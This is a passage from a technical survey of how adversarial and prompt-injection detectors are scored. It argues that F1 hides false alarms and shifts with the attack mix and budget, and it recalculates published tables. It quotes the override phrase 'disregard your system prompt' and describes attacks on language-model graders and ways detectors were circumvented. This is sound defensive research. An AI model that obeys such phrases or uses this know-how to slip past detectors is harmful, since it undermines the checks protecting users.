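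The formula for w is open to the objection that its changing weights come from the rewriting. In its usual form as a harmonic mean, F1 gives precision and recall equal weight for every detector, and any nonlinear average would produce changing weights if rewritten as an ordinary one. This objection has some force, but it doesn't affect the result about costs, which holds however one writes F1. The costs are the same for two detectors only if their best F1 scores are equal, so they differ whenever a paper declares a winner on that score.

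Like Alvarez and colleagues, Christen and colleagues want researchers to report precision and recall with every F1 score. With those two numbers and the share of inputs that were attacked, a reader can calculate the false-positive rate.

### Recovering the false alarms from a published table

Raina and colleagues add two or four words to each text to attack language models that grade texts. They published precision and recall alongside best F1 for a detector that uses perplexity under Mistral-7B, an open language model. They tested the detector on machine-written summaries and dialogue replies, with one attacked copy of each clean text, so the data are balanced.

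On balanced data, precision is R / (R + F). Rearranging gives

F = R × (1 − precision) / precision

The last two columns of the table are calculated from their precision and recall figures. Each pair of rows covers one kind of grade, such as how consistent a summary is with its source.

| Texts and grade | Words added | Precision | Recall | Best F1, printed | F1, recalculated | Clean texts flagged |
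|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 2 | 63.5% | 79.4% | 0.706 | 0.706 | 46% |
| Summaries, consistency | 4 | 67.9% | 81.9% | 0.742 | 0.742 | 39% |
| Summaries, overall | 2 | 53.9% | 98.8% | 0.696 | 0.697 | 85% |
| Summaries, overall | 4 | 64.7% | 81.3% | 0.720 | 0.721 | 44% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 2 | 66.2% | 84.4% | 0.817 | 0.742 | 43% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 4 | 74.8% | 79.5% | 0.771 | 0.771 | 27% |
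| Dialogue, overall | 2 | 75.2% | 78.8% | 0.769 | 0.770 | 26% |
| Dialogue, overall | 4 | 78.5% | 85.1% | 0.817 | 0.817 | 23% |

A small change in best F1 can accompany a large change in false alarms. When the attack on the overall grade of summaries adds four words instead of two, best F1 rises from 0.696 to 0.720, while the share of clean texts flagged falls from about 85% to about 44%. The test set has 1,280 clean summaries, 16 for each of 80 source passages, so false alarms fall from roughly 1,080 to 570. Recall also falls, from 98.8% to 81.3%. With two added words, the detector flags about 92% of all texts, attacked or clean, and its best F1 is only 0.03 above the floor.

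Much of this change may come from the threshold, because the highest F1 for the two-word attack lay at a much looser one. No threshold gives an F1 above 0.696 for that attack, so at a false-positive rate of 44% the detector could catch at most 77% of the attacked summaries. At the same rate, it catches 81% with four added words. The longer phrase is therefore easier to detect at that rate, by at least four percentage points, but the gap could be much smaller than the halving of false alarms suggests.

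The row for dialogue continuity with two added words contains an error. A precision of 66.2% and a recall of 84.4% give an F1 of 0.742, but the printed value is 0.817. In the other seven rows, the printed and recalculated values agree to within 0.002. The value 0.817 also appears in the last row, where it is correct, so it was probably copied into the wrong place. The mistake could instead be in the precision or recall, in which case the false-positive rate of 43% would also be wrong.

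The error makes the longer phrase look harder to detect for dialogue continuity. The printed best F1 falls from 0.817 to 0.771 when the phrase grows from two words to four, but with the recalculated value it rises from 0.742 to 0.771. For all four grades, best F1 then rises with phrase length and the share of clean texts flagged falls.

Raina and colleagues conclude from these scores that perplexity is fairly effective at separating clean from attacked texts. But with these false-positive rates, it is hard to see it as a usable detector, at least at the thresholds that produced the scores. Even in the best row, it flags 23% of clean texts. They mention marking students' exam answers as one use of automated grading, and no school could treat nearly a quarter of its honest students as suspected cheats.

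The table covers only one detection method, yet the false-positive rates at its eight best F1 scores range from 23% to 85%. Ranking different detectors by best F1 can likewise compare them at very different false-positive rates.

### High F1 and harmless prompts that look like attacks

A detector with a very high F1 raises few false alarms on the clean inputs in the test, but other clean inputs may be harder. To study this, *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained three prompt injection detectors, one based on word frequencies and two on small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The main test had 3,918 prompts, 53% of them attacks.

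They then ran the detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks because they discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. They took 872 from public collections of instructions and conversations, selecting them by topic, and wrote the other 600 to be difficult. A typical example is a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Two annotators judged whether each of 200 prompts was harmless and agreed on 199.

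The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.5. For the two language models, the figures are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | F1, main test | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Hard prompts from public collections flagged | Hard prompts written for the test flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
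| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa's F1 of 0.988 means that it flags at most 2.7% of the harmless prompts in the main test, and the measured rate is 1.2%. On hard prompts from public collections, its rate is about 25 times as high. The detectors' ranking can also change. DistilBERT has a higher F1 than the word-frequency model, but it flags 47.0% of all the hard prompts combined, compared with 40.9% for the word-frequency model. However, DistilBERT's rate varied considerably between training runs.

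Choosing the threshold for F1 did not help with false alarms. When Shire and Kim used the threshold with the highest F1 on separate validation data, DeBERTa still flagged 33% of the hard prompts from public collections. That threshold also varied from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five training runs, because F1 barely changed over most of the scale.

They then tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the hard prompts from public collections. None of the detectors had one. The lowest share of these prompts that DeBERTa could flag with an F1 of at least 0.95 was 22.6% on average. In one training run, it gave 32% of all the hard prompts a score of 0.9 or more, as high as it gives to real attacks, so a threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also miss many attacks.

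Shire and Kim point out that these rates do not predict how often the detectors would raise false alarms in ordinary use, because they deliberately chose difficult prompts. A company whose customers rarely discuss security would see far fewer false alarms, while a forum for security researchers might see rates close to these. Even the low rate on ordinary prompts can be a burden when attacks are rare. They calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be correct.

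F1 would show only a little of the problem even if the main test included hard prompts. If all 872 prompts from public collections were added, DeBERTa's false-positive rate would rise from 1.2% to about 11%, but its F1 would fall only from 0.988 to about 0.93, which many readers would still consider strong.

F1 can also barely change when retraining greatly reduces false alarms. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data. These were similar in style to the hard prompts they had written for the test, but none were the same. After retraining, DeBERTa flagged 0.1% of the hard prompts written for the test, down from 48.1%, but still flagged 31.0% of those from public collections. Its F1 on the main test rose only from 0.988 to 0.989.

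## How does the mix of clean and attacked inputs change the score?

F1 depends on the share of attacked inputs, p, as well as on the true-positive and false-positive rates. Adding attacked inputs to a test, or removing clean ones, can therefore raise F1 even if both rates stay the same. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the share, for example at one half. Many instead let the attack determine it, so a more successful attack can raise the share, and therefore F1, without being easier to detect.

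### Raising F1 by adding anomalies

The clearest demonstration comes from anomaly detection. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, tested a one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal records look like and gives high scores to records that differ from them. They used three standard datasets: Arrhythmia (452 records, 14.6% anomalies), Thyroid (3,772 records, 2.5%) and KDD Cup (494,020 network connections, 19.7%). They ran every experiment 100 times.

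In one experiment, the training data stayed fixed while the number of anomalies in the test set increased. F1 and average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) both rose, but AUC stayed flat. At a fixed threshold, precision rises as anomalies become more common relative to normal records, while recall depends only on the anomalies and the false-positive rate only on the normal records. AUC compares one anomaly with one normal record at a time, so the number of each doesn't affect it.

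Fourure and colleagues then showed how a researcher could use this to inflate a result. They began with an ordinary split, with 20% of the data in the test set. Since the detector trains only on normal records, they next moved the unused anomalies from the other 80% into the test set. After that they cut the test portion to 5%, which removed normal records but no anomalies. Finally, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the test data.

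| Test set | F1, Arrhythmia | F1, Thyroid | F1, KDD Cup | AUC, Arrhythmia | AUC, Thyroid | AUC, KDD Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.102 | 0.809 | 0.935 | 0.736 |
| 20%, plus leftover anomalies | 0.715 | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.806 | 0.931 | 0.735 |
| 5%, plus leftover anomalies | 0.867 | 0.781 | 0.940 | 0.803 | 0.929 | 0.735 |
| The same, with the best threshold | 0.888 | 0.803 | 0.971 | 0.799 | 0.929 | 0.737 |

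Part of the jump between the first two rows comes from a change in the threshold, which is set on the training data in the first row and on the test data in the second. But from the second row to the third, the threshold rule stays the same and the score still rises by 0.13 to 0.18.

The final Arrhythmia score of 0.888 is only slightly better than the F1 of 0.87 that flagging every record would give. The dataset has about 66 anomalies, and a 5% test portion contains only about 19 normal records, so anomalies make up about 77% of the test set.

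The table also shows why Fourure and colleagues conclude that F1 cannot show which dataset is harder. KDD Cup always has the lowest AUC of the three, but its F1 is the lowest only in the first row and the highest in all the others. In artificial data, where they controlled the difficulty by placing the anomalies nearer to or further from the normal points, the harder dataset also had the higher F1 once they added enough extra anomalies.

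They recommend reporting AUC and putting every available anomaly in the test set. On Arrhythmia, the extra anomalies cut the standard deviation of the AUC from 0.065 to 0.020.

Precision falls when attacks are rare, and a defender needs to know this, which is partly why Alvarez and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. This is a good reason to choose an attacked share that matches the expected use, but it doesn't justify a share that results from how someone happened to split the data. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, like ROC AUC, does not change with the mix.

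### Disjoint and paired test sets

In adversarial detection, the share of attacked inputs often depends on how researchers combine them with clean ones. Yoo and colleagues describe two designs. In the disjoint design, they draw two separate samples of texts. They use one as the clean texts, then attack the correctly classified texts in the other and keep the successful attacks. In the paired design, they use one sample, counting all its original texts as clean and the successful attacks on them as attacked.

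In the disjoint design, researchers can choose what share of the texts is attacked, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of clean and attacked texts in their main results. In the paired design, the number of attacked texts per clean text equals the classifier's accuracy multiplied by the attack's success rate. With an accuracy of 94.2% and a success rate of 5%, there are 4.7 attacked texts for every 100 clean ones.

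Their appendix repeats the tests with the paired design. The table shows their density detector's results on AG News with BERT, at a false-positive rate of 10%. The BAE attack uses a language model to suggest replacement words, and TF-adj is the stricter version of TextFooler. The third column is calculated from the accuracy and the success rate.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacked texts per 100 clean | TPR, paired | AUC, paired | F1, paired | F1, disjoint |
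|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81% | 76 | 96.0% | 0.970 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| PWWS | 57% | 54 | 89.8% | 0.954 | 0.862 | 0.893 |
| BAE | 14% | 13 | 94.0% | 0.962 | 0.699 | 0.937 |
| TF-adj | 5% | 4.7 | 96.6% | 0.966 | 0.474 | 0.954 |

The detector catches about 96% of the successful attacks by both TextFooler and TF-adj, yet its paired F1 is 0.919 for TextFooler and 0.474 for TF-adj. Almost all of this difference comes from the mix of clean and attacked texts. Computing F1 from the third column, the same true-positive rates and a 10% false-positive rate gives 0.918, 0.862, 0.697 and 0.473, all within 0.002 of the published scores. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, the same rates would give 0.932 for TextFooler and 0.935 for TF-adj.

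The paired design can also make a detector look worse because the model it protects is harder to fool. On IMDb reviews under TF-adj, the density detector caught 98.8% of the successful attacks on BERT and 99.1% of those on RoBERTa. In the disjoint test, its F1 was slightly higher for RoBERTa (0.959) than for BERT (0.950). In the paired test, its F1 was much lower for RoBERTa (0.621) than for BERT (0.737) because fewer of the attacks on RoBERTa succeeded.

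These distortions affect comparisons between attacks and between models, but not the order of the detectors within one test, because Yoo and colleagues set every detector to the same false-positive rate. The detector that catches more attacks then has the higher F1, whatever the mix of clean and attacked inputs. When detectors have different false-positive rates, as they usually do in a ranking by best F1, the mix can change their order.

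### What happens when the budget grows

A budget sweep repeats a test at several attack budgets, and a larger budget usually raises the fooling rate. Suppose a detector always catches 80% of successful attacks and flags 10% of clean inputs. Suppose also that the model classifies every clean input correctly, the researchers attack each one once, and only successful attacks count. The F1 formula then gives these scores.

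| Fooling rate | Attacked share | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 38% | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 44% | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The detector performs identically at every budget, but a plot of F1 against the budget would make stronger attacks look easier to detect. The same effect can hide a real decline. If the true-positive rate fell from 80% to 60% while the fooling rate rose from 20% to 80%, F1 would be 0.70 in both cases.

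The mix can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A catches 90% of attacks and flags 20% of clean inputs, while detector B catches 70% and flags 2%. At a fooling rate of 20%, B has the higher F1 (0.78 against 0.62), but at 80%, A does (0.84 against 0.81). The threshold that gives the best F1 would also change with the mix, so differences in best F1 across mixes would reflect both the mix and the threshold.

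Fooling rates vary this much in practice. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) introduced TF-adj, whose stricter constraints cut the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. On SST-2, Yoo and colleagues got only about 80 successful examples from 1,700 texts.

### Each budget selects different inputs

Even with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, two attack budgets are not comparable if the attacks succeed on different inputs. At a small budget, an attack succeeds mainly on inputs whose classification is easy to change. A larger budget adds inputs whose classification is harder to change.

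Suppose 20 of 100 inputs are easy to attack, and a detector catches 50% of the attacks on those 20 and 90% of the attacks on the rest, at any budget. If a small budget fools the model only on the 20 easy inputs, the detector's true-positive rate on successful attacks is 50%. If a larger budget fools it on those 20 and 60 others, the detector catches 10 + 54 = 64 of 80 attacks, or 80%. The rate rises even though the detector performs the same on each kind of input. Attacks on the easy inputs could equally be the easiest to detect, in which case the rate would fall as the budget grew. AUC shifts in the same way because the budget changes which attacked inputs it averages over.

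For images, this selection follows almost directly from the definition of the budget. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines an input's margin as the size of the smallest change that alters the model's decision. An ideal attack with budget ε succeeds on every input whose margin is no larger than ε, so it still succeeds on those inputs when the budget is larger.

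Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether models also have low confidence on these inputs. They estimated the margins of 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and compared each margin with the gap between the model's two highest class scores, which is small when confidence is low. The models they tested had all been trained to resist attacks, and all but two showed a strong correlation, up to 0.86. The comparison means less for ordinary models, where even a small attack budget may be enough to change the label of nearly every image.

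Nazemi and Fieguth (2019), in *Potential adversarial samples for white-box attacks*, found a similar but looser pattern. The 61% of CIFAR-10 test images nearest a model's decision boundaries accounted for more than 82% of successful iFGSM attacks and 92% of successful DeepFool attacks.

However, a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to which inputs are easy to attack. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, trained a small classifier to predict how easily an image can be attacked from a model's internal representation of it. In finding CIFAR-100 images that resisted attack on every model, the classifier reached a best F1 of 0.565, compared with 0.026 for the target model's own confidence. The most confident predictions were therefore often not the hardest to overturn. It is safer to say that a small budget selects inputs near the decision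 boundary than that it selects inputs with low model confidence.

A test that keeps only successful attacks may use different inputs for each attack, and for text the sets can be largely different. For images, Raina and Gales found that two related attacks ranked inputs in a similar order of difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.84 or more. In their companion paper on text, they found correlations below 0.2 between TextFooler and BAE. Each of the four text attacks they tried fooled the models on 61% to 85% of the correctly classified SST-2 texts, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. They attribute this to the different rules the attacks follow when choosing replacement words.

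The kind of attack that succeeds may also change with the budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that alter features the model uses to predict the label from attacks that exploit other flaws. It finds that adversarially trained models lose robustness once the changes are large enough to manipulate the predictive features.

### What papers do with failed attacks

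Mozes and colleagues count only successful attacks. They match each set of attacked texts with an equal number of randomly drawn clean texts and average the scores over 10,000 draws. Without this balancing, the mix would vary between attacks, because some attacks succeed far more often than others. On 2,000 IMDb reviews, random synonym substitution lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from about 93.4% to 87.3%, which means roughly 120 successes, while PWWS had about 1,050.

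With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, FGWS has an F1 of 0.866 against random substitution and 0.823 against PWWS. Comparing each set of successful attacks with all 2,000 original reviews would have lowered the scores to about 0.50 and 0.79, and made random substitution look by far the harder attack to detect. But resampling the clean texts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few attacked ones. With 120 successful attacks, the true-positive rate of 83.5% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

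In their tests of the residue detector, Raina and Gales instead attack every text and keep the result whether or not it fools the model. This fixes the attacked share at about one half and uses the same texts throughout. The attacked class therefore includes many failed attacks. Between 23% (Twitter messages) and 48% (DBpedia) of the attacks on correctly classified texts did not change the label.

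In a budget sweep, a smaller proportion of attacks would fail as the budget grew, which can also change F1. Suppose a detector catches 80% of successful attacks but only 40% of failed ones, and flags 10% of clean inputs. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, F1 is 0.61 when 20% of attacks succeed and 0.79 when 80% do. Attacking every input therefore keeps the attacked share constant, but the mix of successful and failed attacks can still change F1.

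Yoo and colleagues measured how AUC changes when failed attacks count as attacked inputs. AUC changed little for TextFooler and PWWS, which mostly succeed, but dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj. The density detector still beat the simpler Gaussian method considerably in most cases. Yoo and colleagues warn that some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text, so a low detection rate does not necessarily mean that the attack is well hidden.

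AUC depends on which attacked inputs a test contains, though not on how many, and including failed attempts can lower it substantially. On IMDb, TF-adj succeeds on 11% of BERT's correctly classified reviews, and the density detector's AUC on those successes is 0.987. If the failed attempts scored exactly like clean text, the AUC for all attempts together would be 0.11 × 0.987 + 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.55.

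Whether a detector should flag failed attacks depends on its purpose. If it exists only to prevent wrong labels, a failed attack does no harm. But Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that collects reviews to learn what customers think. An altered review can mislead the company even if the classifier labels it correctly.

### Making budgets comparable

Researchers can keep the attacked share the same at every budget without discarding any data. They can measure the true-positive and false-positive rates on all their inputs, then calculate F1 for a chosen share. They can also design the test to have equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests a detector that compares a model's predictions for an image and a simplified copy of it. Each test combines six attacked versions of each of 1,000 images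 with 6,000 clean images.

Researchers should attack the same source inputs at every budget. To isolate the budget's effect on the detector, they can report a separate result for the inputs on which the attack succeeds at every budget. This group stays the same across budgets, but it contains the inputs that are easiest to attack, so the result is weak evidence about the others.

Papers should report separate detection rates for successful and failed attacks, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an earlier paper on the same kind of detector, does. If a paper gives both rates at each budget, along with the fooling rate and the false-positive rate, readers can calculate F1 for any mix of clean and attacked inputs. It should also give the number of successful attacks, since small budgets often produce few. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 1,000 inputs and the detector catches 80% of those 50, the standard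 error is almost 6 percentage points, enough to hide a modest difference between two budgets.

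## Does a stronger attack make detection easier or harder?

A detector may catch a different share of strong attacks than of weak ones, even if researchers attack the same inputs at every budget and keep the mix of clean and attacked inputs constant. In published tests, the share caught sometimes rises with attack strength and sometimes falls, occasionally for the same detector. One reason is that "stronger" can mean several things.

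### What makes an attack stronger

An attack can be stronger because it changes the input more, with a larger epsilon or more substituted words. It can also aim for higher confidence in the wrong label. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, but the Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ (kappa), that can make it continue. A model computes a raw score for each label before converting the scores to probabilities, and the attack tries to make the wrong label's raw score exceed every other by at least κ. When it succeeds with κ = 10, the wrong label is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as any other. An attack can also search for longer, taking more steps or querying the model more often within the same limits on changes to the input.

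These kinds of strength usually increase together, because a larger budget lets an attack go beyond the point where the label changes. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) measured this for CIFAR-10 photographs and an attack with an epsilon of 8/255. On a straight line from the original image to the attacked one, the label changed 43% of the way on average. The rest of the change moved the image further into the wrong class.

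Roth and colleagues' own detector caught nearly the same share of attacks after 10 steps as after 1,000. The number of steps can matter more for other detectors. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier image detector, CTT, at one small budget. Its strict version caught 96.5% of successful attacks by the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, but only 49.9% of successful attacks that took many steps. Part of the gap may arise because the two attacks succeed on different images.

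### More trace, or a better disguise

A simple calculation shows how a larger change to the input can affect a detector that uses the model's internal features. Suppose the detector's score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, the two averages are 10 units apart, and ordinary inputs vary by 1 unit in every direction. An attack moves an input from one average towards the other and also pushes it sideways, where ordinary inputs are rare.

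| Distance moved towards the wrong class | Score, if the sideways shift is half as large | Score, if the sideways shift is equally large |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the boundary) | 31 | 50 |
| 8 | 20 | 68 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 |

With the smaller sideways shift, the score falls once the input has crossed the boundary, because the input now resembles ordinary members of the wrong class, but the score keeps rising with the larger shift. Perplexity doesn't depend on the attacked model's confidence, and text with more odd words usually has higher perplexity, so a larger change mostly makes the attack easier for a perplexity detector to detect.

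Zhang and colleagues prove a related limit for images. They define the margin of an input as the gap between the model's two highest class scores. If an attack of L2 size ε changes the label, then

margin of attacked image ≤ √2 × L × ε − margin of original image

where L, the Lipschitz constant, bounds how fast the model's scores can change as the image changes. With L = 1 and an original margin of 0.3, the attacked image can have a margin of at most 0.12 at ε = 0.3, but up to 0.41 at ε = 0.5. An attack with a small budget must therefore end near the decision boundary, where a detector can find it by flagging small margins. With a larger budget, the attacked image can have as wide a margin as an ordinary photograph.

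Zhang and colleagues use this result to build detectors that take the attack budget as a setting and flag a wider band of margins as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, one of them caught every successful attack at all four budgets in their main comparison, but its false-positive rate rose from 15% at ε = 0.05 to 30% at 0.1, 75% at 0.3 and 93% at 0.5. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, F1 would fall from 0.93 at the smallest budget to 0.68 at the largest, barely above the 0.667 from flagging every image. The false-positive rate also depends on the classifier. Training it on attacked images, which widens the margins of ordinary ones, cut the rate of a second, similar detector at ε = 0.5 from 94% to 32%.

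Roth and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Their attacked images were slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than the originals, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by an epsilon of 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the largest of those four budgets. Closeness to the boundary doesn't help a detector find attacks of that strength, so the detector has to use some other sign.

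### Tests in which strong attacks were easier to catch

Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an image many times and records how the model's raw scores shift. An attack depends on a precise change, which noise partly undoes, so the scores of an attacked image tend to shift back towards the original label. The detector compares the average shift towards each of the other labels with the usual shift for clean images, and flags the image if any shift exceeds its threshold. On CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network, it caught 95.0% of attacks and flagged 0.8% of clean images.

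Two tests varied the strength of the attack. The first changed epsilon, and the second kept the attack's change to each pixel value with probability q and otherwise set it to zero, so about half of the changes remained at q = 0.5. The detection rate rose with epsilon and with q, while the classifier's accuracy fell. The two trends roughly cancelled out. When a correction step replaced the labels of flagged images with its best guess at the original labels, accuracy held up across the whole range.

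However, their detection rate includes failed attacks, so part of the rise may reflect the growing share of successful ones. The curves are also mainly of historical interest now. When Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who accounted for the noise, detection fell to 71–81%, and in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented the detector with an attack designed for it.

More recent work on images has found that stronger attacks are also easier for other detectors to catch. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested EPS-AD, a strong recent detector, on unseen attacks. Its AUC averaged 0.94 at epsilons of 8/255 and 16/255 and was notably lower at 4/255. People also find large changes easier to see. In a trial reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants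 did poorly on slightly altered images but recognised more than 80% of those altered with an epsilon of 8/255.

### Tests in which confident attacks were harder to catch

Much of the evidence in the other direction comes from attacks that aim for higher confidence. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) studies a detector that Ma and colleagues proposed the same year. The detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data around an input spread out. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the estimate is −1 divided by the average of log(rᵢ / rₖ). An average of −0.5 gives a dimensionality of 2. When the neighbours are all almost equally far away, the average is closer to zero, and an average of −0.05 gives 20. The detector computes this estimate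 at every layer of the model and learns from examples which patterns indicate an attack.

Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack, a variant that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For each confidence setting, they trained the detector on the same attack at that setting, which should favour the detector. They also trained a version on all five settings together. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected on CIFAR-10.

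| κ | Carlini–Wagner, trained on this κ | Carlini–Wagner, trained on all five | Elastic-net, trained on this κ | Elastic-net, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% | 43% | 43% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 60% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% | 47% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% | 44% | 45% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 41% | 43% |

Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the detector trained on the matching setting caught fewer than half as many adversarial inputs at κ = 20 as at κ = 0. Lu and colleagues do not give the false-positive rates for these results, but AUC also fell, from 0.99 to 0.83, so a threshold shift cannot explain the whole decline. The elastic-net attack was hard to detect even at κ = 0, easier at 10, and then harder again. On the digits, detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 59% at κ = 0 to 31% at 30, then rose to 49% at 40.

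Although training on all five settings gave the detector five times as many attacked examples, the detector lost its advantage on low-confidence attacks and gained almost nothing on the others. A defender therefore cannot assume that training on a wider range of attacks will make this detector work at every attack strength.

The same detector showed the opposite trend in another of their experiments, which used attacks created on one model against a second model that the detector was protecting. On CIFAR-10, detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 1% at κ = 0 to 18% at κ = 40. The second model classified 96% of the attacked images correctly at κ = 0 and 84% at κ = 40, so these detection rates mostly describe failed attacks.

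### One attack with opposite effects

Yoo and colleagues compared several detectors on the same stronger attack. Their usual attacks on IMDb reviews stop when the label changes. The stronger versions continue until the model is more than 90% confident in the wrong label, which brings the text closer to that class in the model's internal features. The table shows each detector's AUC on the usual attack, then on the stronger one.

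| Attack and model | Perplexity | FGWS | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 0.769 → 0.790 | 0.871 → 0.879 | 0.977 → 0.947 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 0.784 → 0.844 | 0.880 → 0.905 | 0.986 → 0.929 |
| PWWS, BERT | 0.717 → 0.737 | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.952 → 0.924 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 0.761 → 0.817 | 0.936 → 0.953 | 0.972 → 0.920 |

In all four cases, perplexity and FGWS improve and the density detector gets worse. Yoo and colleagues report that the density detector loses 2.8 to 5.2 points, but the two scores for TextFooler on RoBERTa differ by 5.7 points, not the 5.0 they list. For PWWS on RoBERTa, FGWS overtakes the density detector.

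The likely explanation is that the attack became stronger in several ways at once. To reach 90% confidence, it had to substitute more words, which made the text easier to detect with perplexity and FGWS, while the higher confidence led the density detector to rate the text as more normal. The attack also searched for longer, with the average number of queries per text rising from 625 to 786 for TextFooler on RoBERTa. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

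Unlike Lu and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues got some benefit from extra training. They briefly retrained the classifier on 80 texts from the usual attacks, so that it became less certain about such texts. This recovered 0.9 to 2.5 points of the density detector's AUC against the stronger attacks, though FGWS still did better against PWWS on RoBERTa.

Opposite trends can also occur inside a single detector. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) describe an image detector that combines two scores. The recovery score measures the error in reconstructing the model's earlier layers from its last one. The output score measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed, relative to the change in the internal features. On CIFAR-10, under four standard attacks at ten epsilons from 0.01 to 0.1, the recovery score's AUC generally rose with epsilon,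 while the output score's AUC often fell.

A possible reason is that one factor in the output score is the prediction's entropy, which is lower when the model is confidently wrong. The combined score varied more smoothly with epsilon than either score alone. It adds the squares of the two scores after putting them on a common scale, where zero is typical of clean images, so both unusually low and unusually high output scores raise it.

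### Counting the changed words

For text, the most direct measure of attack strength is the number of changed words. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, break down some results by this number, but not the detection rate. Their detector ranks words by importance to the prediction, hides each of the top 20 in turn, and measures how far the model's representation of the text moves. A small neural network classifies the pattern of movements. Hiding a word moved the representation about twice as far in attacked texts as in clean ones (0.028 against 0.014 on average).

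They measured what share of the changed words appeared in the top 20. On Yelp restaurant reviews with RoBERTa, one method ranked words by gradients, which show how sensitive the model's output is to each word. Its top 20 included more than 80% of the changed words when the attack had changed one to six. A ranking based on the model's attention weights included less than 40% for the most heavily altered texts. The share tended to fall for every ranking method as the number of changed words grew, but more slowly for gradients.

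The share of changed words that the 20-word list contains falls in heavily altered texts partly because 20 words can be at most 40% of 50 changed words. Text length probably matters too, since the share also fell when Tuck and Verma chose the 20 words at random, as expected if the heavily altered texts were longer. The lower share does not show that these texts are harder to detect. Finding 80% of five changed words gives the detector four altered words to examine, while finding 40% of 50 gives it 20. The detector may not need many, since hiding only five words gave over 98% of the performance of hiding 50.

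The correlation between finding the changed words and detecting the attack also varied by dataset and attack. Across ranking methods, models and attacks, the rank correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.26 on IMDb, which is not statistically significant with 24 results. It was −0.10 for DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters instead of replacing words.

### Predicting one budget from another

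A trend measured for one kind of attack may not hold for another, even with the same detector. Zhang and colleagues tested the strict version of CTT on CIFAR-10, where it had a constant false-positive rate of 3.0%. Doubling the budget of the multi-step attack from 0.01 to 0.02 raised the detection rate from 16.6% to 49.9%, but doubling the budget of the one-step attack from 0.02 to 0.04 lowered it from 96.5% to 93.1%. The attacker's aim also matters. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested a detector for network data against an attacker with full access to it, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.66 as the budget grew.

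There is therefore no general rule for extrapolating from one budget to another, and even two or three measurements of the same attack may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues also tested ContraNet, which flags images that it reconstructs poorly. With a false-positive rate of 9%, it caught 87.0% of attacks at ε = 0.05, 87.8% at 0.1 and 74.6% at 0.3. A straight line through the last two results would give about 61% at ε = 0.5, but the measured rate was 85.0%. Each rate comes from about 500 successful attacks, so its standard error is at most about 2 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference.

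## Can a test at a single attack budget pick the wrong detector?

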